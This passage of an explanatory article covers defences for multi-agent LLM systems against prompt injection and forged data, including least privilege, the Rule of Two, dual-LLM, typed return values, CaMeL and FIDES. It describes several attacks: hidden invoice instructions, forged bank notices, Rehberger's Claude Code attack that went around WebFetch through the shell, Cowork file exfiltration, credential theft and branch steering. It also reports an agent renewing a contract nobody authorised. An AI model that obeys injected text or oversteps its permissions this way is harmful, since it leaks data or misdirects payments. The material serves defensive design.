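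Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the attacker's demand and hid its purpose, so the suspicious wording never reached Sonnet 4. With the roles reversed, attacks always failed in four of six test conditions and succeeded at most once in 84 questions in the other two. In this system, a strong model gave much more protection as a subagent than as the orchestrator. However, the experiment tested only one pair of models and changed the email agent along with the database agent, so the stronger email agent may have refused some of the requests.

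Showing the orchestrator the attacker's exact words would help it recognise an attack, but would also expose it to the original injection. The risk may be worth taking if the orchestrator rarely obeys injected instructions and the reader often hides them in a harmless-looking summary. An orchestrator that pulls in a subagent's whole transcript, as Garg's did, takes this risk even if it isn't checking for attacks.

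Even without the original wording, the orchestrator can compare a request with the user's task. Paying an invoice doesn't require the full client list, so a good model has reason to refuse in attack A, even if the demand is politely worded. It has less reason to question a request to send a payment confirmation to a new address. The comparison is also harder when the bookkeeper's instructions are broad.

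To block an injected request, the orchestrator also has to see it before any agent acts on it. It may not see the request in time if subagents message each other directly, as in the coding team in *Mind Viruses*, or if a subagent that reads the attacker's text can also send email.

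## Limiting what a compromised subagent can do

The office assistant's reader has no email tool, so it can't email anyone even if attack A fools it completely. This protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks, so it works as well for a cheap model as for an expensive one. If the attacker controls everything the reader writes and every tool call it makes, the damage depends on what the software lets the reader reach and on what the orchestrator does with the reader's report.

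### Least privilege and privilege separation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out the principle of least privilege, which limits the damage from an error or attack by giving every program and user only the access needed for the job. They also recommended that programs start with no access and receive it by explicit permission. People notice a missing permission because the program stops working, but they may not notice a missing prohibition.

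Privilege separation applies the same principle inside a single program. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applies it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. An OpenSSH server needs extensive rights to check passwords and start sessions for any user, but it also has to process messages from strangers who haven't logged in. Provos and colleagues split these jobs between two processes. One handles the strangers' messages and has almost no rights. For anything privileged, such as a password check, it sends a request to the other process, the monitor, which accepts only a short list of requests. An attacker who takes over the first process can make those requests but can't use the server's full rights.

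A cheap reader that reports to an orchestrator with payment tools resembles OpenSSH's design, except that the OpenSSH monitor is ordinary code that handles a fixed set of requests. The orchestrator is a language model that reads free text, so a compromised reader can send it any request that can be written in text.

### Separate limits for each subagent

For an agent, least privilege means limiting its tools, credentials, network access and files. Software has to enforce these limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls instructions alone a weak defence, since an attack that fools the model can also persuade it to ignore a rule in its prompt. For the Friday payments, the office could set these limits:

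| | Reader | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Open a file | Look up a supplier, schedule a payment, email the bookkeeper |
| Credentials | None | A temporary one for this task |
| Network | None | The payment system and the mail server |
| Files | This week's invoices | Supplier records, but no invoices |

In the original example, the orchestrator could also look up the client list. It doesn't need the list to pay suppliers, so this version removes that access, and attack A fails even if it fools both models. If the bookkeeper wants the list for another job, the software could grant access for that job alone. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task for the same reason. It also warns that stopping an agent doesn't cancel a credential that another service has already received, so the office would have to revoke it separately.

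One broad permission can undo the other limits. A shell, which lets an agent run commands on the computer, can replace many missing tools. If the reader had a shell and an open network connection, it could send data out without an email tool. If it could also open the file containing the office's mail password, it might send the data from the company's own account. OpenAI therefore advises companies to test permissions in combination as well as individually.

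Having permission to use a tool doesn't authorise every use of it. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoice processing running. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to where an action takes effect, for instance in the payment system.

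Attack B could fail at that point too. The payment system could refuse any account number that isn't already on file for the supplier and hold the payment until an employee has called the supplier. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this kind of rule to a lock that needs two keys. They called it separation of privilege, not to be confused with the similarly named OpenSSH technique. The agent could pay suppliers but not change their accounts, so a forged notice would have to fool a person as well. Honest suppliers who change banks would wait a little longer for their money, which seems acceptable.

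### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to find the private data and send it. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this theft.

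The original office assistant had the client list, the invoices and an email tool, so it fails the test. It has to keep the invoices because its job is to read them. The office can remove the client list or restrict email to the bookkeeper's address. Doing both is safer because the supplier records, which the orchestrator needs, are also private.

The test has to cover the whole system. In the office assistant, the reader sees the untrusted content and the orchestrator holds the private data and the email tool, so neither agent appears to have all three. Naik and colleagues' attack on a staff database succeeded against a similarly divided system because the agents passed the attacker's demand along.

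Ways to send data out can also be hard to recognise. Even a tool that only reads web pages reveals to each site the address it requests, which can contain private information. Anthropic therefore restricted the fetching tool in its chat app, which is separate from Claude Code's, to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes how Ayush Paul got around this restriction in 2026. The tool would also open links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site of nested links that the model could follow to spell out a user's name letter by letter. The site extracted the name, home city and employer of the user. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

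Attack B falls outside the trifecta because the fraudster wants money rather than data, so an office could remove every route for leaking the client list and still pay the wrong account.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's test to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

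- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. An agent may also switch between permitted combinations. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet, then gains access to internal systems but permanently loses the ability to communicate outside.

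The invoice assistant needs all three properties to do its whole job, so the office has to give one up or supervise the assistant. The most practical choice is to let the assistant prepare payments and have the bookkeeper approve them. The office could instead accept invoices only from trusted senders, but attack B imitates a trusted supplier, and a criminal who had broken into the supplier's real mailbox would pass even a careful sender check. It could also block the assistant from sensitive systems, but then the assistant couldn't schedule payments.

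People are bad at reviewing a long series of approval requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but in a later Anthropic study, which Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request partway through a session, and only 13.6% refused it. A bookkeeper who clicks through forty payments every Friday probably won't notice one altered account number. If the software asked for approval only when an account number differed from the one on file, requests would be rare and each would show the bookkeeper what to check.

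A system with subagents can also seem to satisfy the Rule of Two when it doesn't. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, and each subagent normally starts with one. The office assistant might therefore seem to comply, with one property in the reader and two in the orchestrator. But the reader's report brings the attacker's words, or a paraphrase of them, into the orchestrator's session. If the report counts as untrusted input, as it should, the orchestrator has all three properties.

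Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that it doesn't cover agents' mistakes or less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. Excluding misinformation makes sense for a chatbot whose user can judge the answer, but in a pipeline another agent may act on it. In attack B, that agent sends a payment to a criminal.

### How Claude Code reads a web page

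Claude Code's web-fetching tool, WebFetch, puts a small model between the main model and the open web. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes the basic process. Mikhail, in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, adds details from an inspection of the running software in October 2025:

1. The main model supplies a web address and a question about the page.
2. Software checks the site with an Anthropic service that can refuse it, then downloads the page.
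3. The software converts the page to plain text with simple formatting and cuts it off at a fixed length.
4. A small, fast model receives the text and the question, and writes an answer.
5. For most fetches, the main model sees only this answer.

If the page redirects to a different site, the tool returns the new address instead of following it, and the main model decides whether to make another request.

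In 2025 the small model was Claude Haiku 3.5, and it had no system prompt. Its prompt contained the page, followed by the question and a request to answer only from the page and quote no more than 125 characters at a time. Mikhail suspects that Anthropic designed it this way to save money, respect copyright and make injections harder, since an attacker would have to fool two models in turn.

The prompt Mikhail found doesn't tell the small model to ignore instructions in the page. The limit on quotation might break up an attacker's exact wording, though the model could still paraphrase a demand. The stronger protection is that the small model only returns an answer. An attacker who manipulates it can put a few misleading sentences in the main model's context, but gains no direct control over the user's files.

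The design also hides information from the main model. Anthropic warns that an answer may omit a detail because the question didn't cover it. It suggests asking a more specific question or using curl, a standard download command, to get the raw page through the shell. This is sensible advice for a programmer who needs an exact line of documentation, but it also lets the main model bypass the reader.

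### An attack that went around the reader

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack by this other route. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger asked Claude Code, running on Opus 5, to summarise a web page. The server refused WebFetch's request, so the main agent tried a shell command instead, although Rehberger hadn't told it to. The command downloaded a set of files, and while working out how to read them, the agent ran a program Rehberger had hidden there. In one version, that program started a second Claude Code session with its own tools.

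Rehberger tested three versions five times each, and each version succeeded three or four times. The samples are small, and Rehberger says the tests represent a motivated attack but are not comprehensive.

The agent was running in auto mode, in which a classifier model approves or blocks most proposed actions in place of the user. Anthropic had just made this mode the default on most paid plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Rehberger's attack nevertheless got past the classifier. In a few runs, Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command, according to Willison's *Breaking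 Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

The commenter hyperpape objected that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never treated malicious instructions on the website as its user's. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack". The attacker arranged the setting, and the agent took a series of steps in it that each looked reasonable. This difference may explain how Rehberger succeeded so soon after 720 injections had failed, since a test built around hidden instructions could easily miss an attack that doesn't need any. It also makes the attack more like forged evidence than like attack A.

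Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company considers auto mode a convenience with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Willison supports Rehberger's advice to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach), limit their network access, and keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox.

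The finding provides little evidence about how well WebFetch's small model resists attacks, because Rehberger never had to compromise it. A reader subagent protects the main agent only if the main agent has no other way to get the raw content. In Claude Code, a user can provide another way by accident. Anthropic explains that a rule allowing WebFetch to visit a site also allows sandboxed shell commands to reach it. Someone who approves a supplier's website for the reader therefore also approves direct downloads from it.

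The office can close these routes by giving the orchestrator neither a shell nor a tool that opens invoices. But this weakens the defence against attack B. In Wang and Mannby's small comparison of remedies, the orchestrator made no errors when it read the genuine record itself. The office can keep most of that benefit by letting the orchestrator look up the old account number in the company's own records, but not open the notice, which anyone could have sent. The lookup is safe provided that nothing from an invoice gets into those records without a check.

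### How Anthropic contains its own agents

Anthropic tries to limit damage first through the environment an agent runs in, and then through the model's behaviour. It uses a different kind of isolation for each of three products.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | No access to the user's own files |
| Claude Code with its sandbox | A restricted process on the user's computer | Can write only in the project folder, with no network by default |
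| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's desktop | Sees only the folders shared with it |

The choice depends partly on the user. A programmer can often judge whether a command is dangerous, so Claude Code can ask about exceptions. Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users, such as the bookkeeper, to read shell commands, so its limits are stricter and always on. Cowork also keeps credentials on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, so code running in the virtual machine can't steal them.

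Sandboxing can make an agent more convenient as well as safer. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't do much harm. But isolation can hinder legitimate monitoring. Cowork's virtual machine kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers, so administrators have to collect logs afterwards instead.

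One failure in Cowork is especially relevant to attack B. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher planted a file containing hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The filter let the upload through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed this by checking that each request carries the key from that user's own session.

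A payment system has the same weakness if it accepts any account number once the office has approved the bank and the supplier's name. The money can still go to a stranger's account unless the office checks the account too.

In another case, an Anthropic employee running a test persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt from an email into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The threat is slightly different from the one considered here, where the attacker can't change the user's request. But a subagent faces a similar problem when a deceived orchestrator gives it a harmful task, because the request comes from the agent it is supposed to obey. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the theft.

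Anthropic also notes that using a subagent as a reader can isolate untrusted content and return only structured facts, but that the main agent may trust the subagent's report more than an ordinary tool result because it came from "us". Wang and Mannby found that models accepted a false report more readily from a subagent than from another agent, which suggests that this worry is justified.

The failures in these products came from parts that Anthropic had built around the standard isolation software, not from that software itself. A small office has even less reason than Anthropic does to write its own sandbox.

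### What subagents can reach by default

Current coding agents don't follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to start with no access. Claude Code subagents, for example, inherit some dangerous tools. According to Anthropic, they run in the background by default, where they keep the tools for running shell commands, editing files and fetching web pages, along with every tool from connected outside services. The built-in Plan and Explore subagents are exceptions because they lack the tools for writing and editing files.

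A developer can limit which tools a subagent may use. One of Anthropic's examples, a "safe-researcher", can read, search and run shell commands. Anthropic says it can't write files, but shell commands ordinarily can, unless a permission rule, a classifier or a sandbox stops them. When a subagent reads hostile documents, withholding the shell matters more than withholding the editing tools.

Subagents also inherit the main conversation's permission mode, which determines which actions need approval. A developer can set a stricter mode for one subagent, but Claude Code ignores it when the main conversation is in auto mode, which is now the default on most paid plans. The classifier still checks the subagent's tool calls, and it reviews the subagent's work and final report before the main agent receives them. This check is useful, but it relies on a model's judgement, and Rehberger's attack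 got past the same classifier.

Codex has tighter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent runs with network access turned off, in a sandbox that typically limits it to the current project. Subagents inherit this sandbox, and a user can make an individual one read-only. But OpenAI says Codex also passes on permission changes made during the session, even if the subagent's own file specifies something else. A user who lifts the restrictions for one task may therefore also lift them for a subagent that was set to read-only.

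So the office can't rely on a configuration file that describes its reader as restricted. Before using the assistant on real invoices, the office should tell the reader to open the client list, run a command and contact an outside address, in the same mode the bookkeeper will use on Fridays. The model may refuse, which would leave the limits untested, so someone should also try the same actions directly with the reader's tools and credentials. The software should block all of these attempts.

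## The dual-LLM pattern and restricted return values

Even if the office takes away all of its reader's tools, the reader still writes a report for the orchestrator, which has to keep its payment tool. That report is the reader's return value, the output a subagent passes back to the model that called it. A designer can withhold the return value from the orchestrator entirely or restrict it to a few narrow kinds of answer. Both approaches work much better against injected instructions than against forged evidence.

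### Acting on text without reading it

Willison proposed the first approach in April 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, calls both models, carries out the tool calls and stores the results under names such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model receives the names but not the contents.

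For one of the Friday invoices, this would work as follows:

1. The controller passes the bookkeeper's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the invoice. The controller opens it, stores the text as `$VAR1` and reports only that it has done so.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the account number in `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the real text into that prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. It obtains the amount in the same way and stores it as `$VAR3`.
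4. The privileged model requests a payment of `$VAR3` to account `$VAR2`.
5. The controller replaces the names with the stored values and calls the payment system.

In attack A, the hidden line reaches the quarantined model as part of `$VAR1`. At worst, the model follows it and returns the demand for the client list instead of an account number. The controller stores the demand as `$VAR2` and notifies the privileged model only that `$VAR2` exists. The privileged model never receives the demand itself, so it can't follow it and doesn't send the list. The payment system then rejects `$VAR2` because it contains a sentence rather than an account number, so the attacker's invoice isn't paid.

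Attack B still gets through the same steps. The quarantined model reads the forged notice and returns the fraudster's account number, which is a valid value for `$VAR2`, and the controller sends the payment to that account. The pattern also removes a possible safeguard, because the strong model never receives the notice and so cannot check it for signs of forgery.

The pattern provides control-flow integrity, meaning untrusted content cannot add a step to the plan of tool calls set by trusted input. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models the pattern formally. In that model, an injection cannot add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong.

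A wrong answer can still leak data if the plan sends it to someone. In one of Dongol's examples, the quarantined model receives the user's private notes and an attacker's email, and drafts a reply that the plan sends to the attacker. An injection gets the model to quote the notes in the reply. Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that this arrangement leaks. The office would have the same problem if it let the quarantined model draft replies to suppliers with the client list in its context. Attack A could then succeed through an email that the assistant was already going to send.

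The stored text can also deceive people. If the controller shows the bookkeeper a summary, it may contain a plausible request for the bookkeeper to send the client list manually. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" for this reason and because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model can undo the protection.

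### Why a summarising subagent is different

An ordinary orchestrator with a reader resembles the dual-LLM pattern, since one model has the tools and the other handles the untrusted text. But the orchestrator reads the reader's summary, and the attacker's text can influence every word of it. Willison warned against this kind of chaining in his original proposal, and the fake error reports described earlier exploit it. He allows one exception, for answers that software can verify, such as a category from a fixed list.

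Researchers don't always make this distinction. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests several defences for multi-agent systems, including one called dual-LLM. A model without tools summarises each tool result and is told to describe any instructions in it neutrally and flag suspicious content. The model with the tools then reads the summary. This may well help, but it relies on the summarising model following its own instructions while it reads text designed to override them.

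The summaries also lost useful information. In a test where several agents fixed bugs in the same code, the defence lowered the bug-fix rate by 9.2 percentage points, even though the summarising model was the same as the main one. The reported attack results cover harmful user requests, compromised agents and collusion between agents, but not text planted by an outsider, so they give little indication of how the defence would handle a hostile invoice. A company considering a product described as "dual-LLM" should ask what the model with the tools can read.

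### Two related patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) lists Willison's pattern as one of six based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

In plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then write to the manager's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add another call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email. Plans with powerful commands leave more room for abuse. For example, an agent that plans only to find and move files could still move sensitive ones to a public drive.

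The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model instance, which returns a narrow answer, and a later step combines the answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. Each instance reads one file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could achieve the same by sending a real one. Separate instances would also help the office assistant, because a hidden line on one invoice could not affect how the reader treats the others.

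Map-reduce is a special case of the dual-LLM pattern. In a more general version, the privileged model can write a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models. Google DeepMind's CaMeL does this and also tracks where each value came from.

### Returning only narrow types of data

Complete isolation is tolerable when the privileged model doesn't need to know what the untrusted text says. But a programming agent that can't read the bug report has to guess what is broken. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested an isolated agent on 232 bug-fixing tasks, and it completed none of them.

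*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no answers or choices from a predefined list. It can return several of these values in arrays of limited length. The privileged model reads the values directly, since none of them is free text that could contain a command.

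Their shopping agent, for example, has to consider customer reviews, any of which could contain an injection. The quarantined model reads each review and gives it two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. An injection can raise its own review's score to 10, but this barely changes the median if there are plenty of honest reviews.

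The bug-fixing agent needs more information, so its quarantined model returns the type of bug, the likely difficulty of the repair, and the file and line numbers of the relevant code. A planning model that hasn't seen the bug report uses these to write three repair plans. A quarantined judge that has seen the report then returns only the number of the best plan.

| Task | Model | Tasks completed: undefended | Tasks completed: defended | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: defended |
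|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The attacks were simple and fixed, but the zeros should hold up better than those of a filter, because an attacker can't write a sentence in a field that accepts only a score. How much the restriction hurts performance depends on how much of the task fits into such fields. A meeting time fits easily, but a bug report often contains explanations that a category and a line number can't convey. Developers also have to design the fields for each task, and the bug-fixing agent's fields took considerable trial and error.

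Jacob and colleagues say that their method does not prevent misinformation. An account number is made up of digits, so a design that accepted any number would fail to stop attack B.

### Returning short hints

Twin Agent allows free text but limits its length. Hu and colleagues observed that successful attacks on the strongest models tend to be long, because the attacker has to persuade the model. But the next step of a task may depend on just one missing fact.

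In this design, two agents work on the task together. The Explore Agent reads everything, including what the Safe Agent has done so far, but can't take privileged actions. The Safe Agent acts without seeing the untrusted text. When the Safe Agent lacks a fact it needs for its next step, the Explore Agent sends a hint of at most 100 characters, or 200 in some tests. A detector screens each hint for injections, and the Safe Agent is instructed to treat hints only as background information.

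On the bug-fixing tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 61.2% without the defence and 62.5% with it, while the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 97.0% to zero. Jacob and colleagues' agent used the same model on a different selection of tasks from the same benchmark and lost about a third of its performance. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with tools, Twin Agent reduced attack success from 41.5% to 0.1% with no overall loss of performance, although the share of Slack tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. In the bug-fixing tests, the second agent roughly doubled the cost.

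Hu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack. They used a language model to search for short hints that would fool the Safe Agent, then planted text in the bug report that told the Explore Agent to copy one of them. In a separate test of this step, the Explore Agent copied the hint every time. In the full test, a malicious hint got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 (4.7%). When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never succeeded, so they attribute the original successes to chance. Even so, 50 independent attempts, each with a 4.7% chance of success, would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

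One of the successful hints contained no command. It falsely claimed that a program failed to load because a certain string was missing from the end of a file. The Safe Agent investigated and added the string, as the attacker wanted. A length limit makes it harder to persuade a model to obey a command, but a lie such as "Supplier's new account is 12345678" fits within 100 characters. The limit is therefore a poor defence against attack B, and Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee against attack A either.

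### How much a return value can carry

One bit distinguishes two possibilities, two bits distinguish four, and k bits distinguish 2^k, so a field with N allowed values can carry at most log₂ N bits.

| Return value | Allowed values | Maximum capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Review score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Bug type from Jacob and colleagues' list | 52 | 5.7 bits |
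| One-hour slot in a seven-day week of nine-hour days | 63 | 6.0 bits |
| Eight-digit account number | 100 million | 26.6 bits |
| 100 characters of plain English text | 95^100 | 657 bits |

The capacities of separate fields add up, so a review with two scores can carry 6.9 bits. A whole number with no size limit can carry far more. A 300-digit number carries almost 1,000 bits, enough to encode about 120 characters of text, which a capable model might decode. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of arrays to prevent such decoding, and developers should limit the size of numbers for the same reason.

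The calculation measures how much an attacker can communicate, but not how much harm the message can do. If the office asks its reader whether a notice of new bank details is genuine and pays the new account whenever the answer is yes, a fraudster needs to control only that one bit.

### What an attacker can do with one bit

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that relies heavily on yes/no answers. The agent operates a computer through the screen, but its planner never sees the screen. The planner writes a program in advance with branches for many situations, such as a cookie banner blocking a page. During the task, a quarantined model describes the screen, a second call checks whether the description matches an expected condition, and the yes/no result selects the next branch. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, this design retained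 up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

An attacker can't add a branch, but can influence which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The quarantined model identifies it as a banner and returns its position, the program clicks on it as planned, and the agent lands on the attacker's website.

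*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this weakness. Attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against the branching design and 90.5% against an ordinary agent that reads the screen before picking each action. Isolating the planner therefore gave almost no protection in this test. But the benchmark concentrates on attacks that work within an approved plan, and the tested design had no additional rules about where data could go. The design still blocks commands to do something outside the plan.

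A one-bit answer can also leak a secret. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both messages are harmless, but an injection can make the model answer 1 exactly when the user's private notes contain a 1. Suppose the office's reader could see an eight-digit account number, and the office paid or queried each invoice depending on the reader's answer. An attacker could use each invoice to ask about one bit of the number, and would have all of it after 27 invoices. The simplest protection is to keep secrets away from any model that reads untrusted text. Using a separate reader for each invoice also keeps other suppliers' details away from that model.

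### Can the quarantined model be cheap?

Using a cheap quarantined model doesn't make actions less safe if the rest of the design is sound. Willison's pattern assumes that this model could be compromised at any moment and relies on the controller to guarantee that actions are safe, so a model that is easier to fool doesn't give an attacker any new tool calls.

Zingrillo and colleagues provide some evidence for this with their own defence, COBRA, which uses GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small local model, to read the screen. Before the task starts, the planner sets limits for each branch, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may send, and software enforces them. None of the 199 attack runs in the benchmark succeeded, and the system completed 97% of tasks that contained no attack. When the researchers turned off the protection that each group of attacks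 targeted, 174 of the 199 runs succeeded. The small model was equally easy to fool in both cases, so the security came from the limits.

COBRA's limits don't establish whether the small model's report is true, and a false report can still select the wrong branch among those allowed. Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction in Twin Agent, where the model that reads untrusted text mainly determines task performance, and the isolation and safeguards around the Safe Agent mainly determine security. However, they used the same model in both roles, so they didn't test how much performance would drop with a cheap reader. In attack B, the fraudster needs only a wrong answer, and in Wang and Mannby's tests, weak readers accepted forged records far more often than strong readers did.

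The office can avoid much of this risk by choosing fields in which a wrong answer does little harm. The reader could return four fields: the supplier, chosen from the list on file; the amount; the due date; and a yes/no answer to whether the document mentions new bank details. With 64 suppliers, the first field carries six bits. Software would take the account number from the company's own records, so the reader would have no field in which to return the fraudster's number. A "yes" in the last field would prompt an employee to phone the supplier. If the reader missed a real change of bank, the office would pay the old account, which would be inconvenient but wouldn't send money to the fraudster. A cheap reader could still misread an amount, so the software should compare it with the order.

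This works because the office knows the acceptable answers in advance. It can't list them in advance if the bookkeeper asks what a new contract says about late payment. A cheap reader that treats a forged clause as real will then mislead the bookkeeper, however well the controller protects the tools.

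## Tracking untrusted data within and across agents

The dual-LLM pattern keeps the attacker's words away from the model that can make payments, but it doesn't record where a value came from. Once the quarantined model has copied the fraudster's account number from a forged notice, the controller treats it like any other account number. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), records each value's source.

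Willison (2025) gives another example of this flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. An attacker who can write in a user's meeting notes changes the email address to which the assistant sends a document.

### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL handles a request in four stages:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a program in a restricted version of Python. It sees no untrusted content.
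2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a line needs a fact from a document, the quarantined model reads the document and returns a value of the requested type.
3. The interpreter attaches a provenance tag to each value, recording where the value came from and who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their tags against a policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

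For the Friday invoices, a simplified program might look like this:

```python
for papers in open_weekly_post():   # one bundle per sender
    supplier = ask_reader("Who sent these?", papers, one_of=SUPPLIERS)
    amount = ask_reader("How much is due?", papers, type=Money)
    account = ask_reader("Which account do we pay?", papers, type=AccountNumber)
    schedule_payment(supplier, amount, account)
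```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. Attack A fails, as in the dual-LLM pattern, because nothing in the papers can add a line to the program. In attack B, `account` contains the fraudster's number, but its tag records that it came from the post. The tag is correct even if the letterhead looks convincing, because no model had to judge the notice.

The office can now require account numbers to come from its own supplier records:

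```python
def may_schedule_payment(supplier, amount, account):
    return account.source == "supplier records"
```

This policy blocks the payment to the fraudster. It also blocks every honest payment, because the program always takes the account number from the post. The privileged model therefore has to replace the line that asks for the account:

```python
    account = account_on_file(supplier)
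```

Honest payments now go through, and the fraudster's number never enters the program.

The interpreter looked up the account under a supplier name that came from the post, so the account depends on the post as well as on the records. A policy that refused any value the post had influenced would therefore still block every payment. The policy above lets an invoice determine which record the program uses, but not what the record contains. A forged invoice could still send money to the wrong supplier on the list or claim too large an amount, so the office needs to compare each payment with an order.

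For account numbers, a payment system that rejects unlisted accounts would give the same protection without CaMeL. Tags are more useful when nobody can list the acceptable values in advance. If the assistant also wrote to suppliers about late payments, the office couldn't list every permitted sentence, but it could forbid the assistant from sending a supplier any text derived from the client list or from another supplier's invoices.

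Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both this burden and the risk of approval fatigue. Willison, having struggled with the permission system of Amazon's cloud service, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies. The burden seems manageable for a fixed weekly job like paying invoices, but much less manageable for an assistant that has to handle any request.

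The quarantined model also adds delay. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it roughly doubles the number of model calls, and a task that requires reading ten emails can take more than ten seconds. In internal tests, reusing plans for repeated requests and reading structured data with ordinary parsers cut delay and token use by up to half. The invoice assistant could do both, since the bookkeeper's request hardly changes from week to week and some suppliers may send machine-readable invoices. A person could also review the reused plan once. A parser can't follow hidden instructions, but it will still copy a false account number.

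### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also labels data, but its planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Each value has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines values, the result is untrusted if any of them was, and only people allowed to read all of them may read the result.

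These labels can prevent leaks even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer emails. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has emailed Alex to ask about them. The labels let only Alex and Priya read her email, and only Alex and Marco read his. Alex is the only one who may read both, so only Alex may read a reply based on both, and the software won't send it to Marco on its own.

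If the planning model reads an untrusted document, its later decisions count as untrusted, and the policy can block the model from using sensitive tools. Where possible, FIDES avoids this by storing the untrusted parts of a tool's result in variables and showing the planning model only the rest. The planning model can query a quarantined model about a variable, and a policy may let it act on a yes/no answer because an attacker can hide so little in one.

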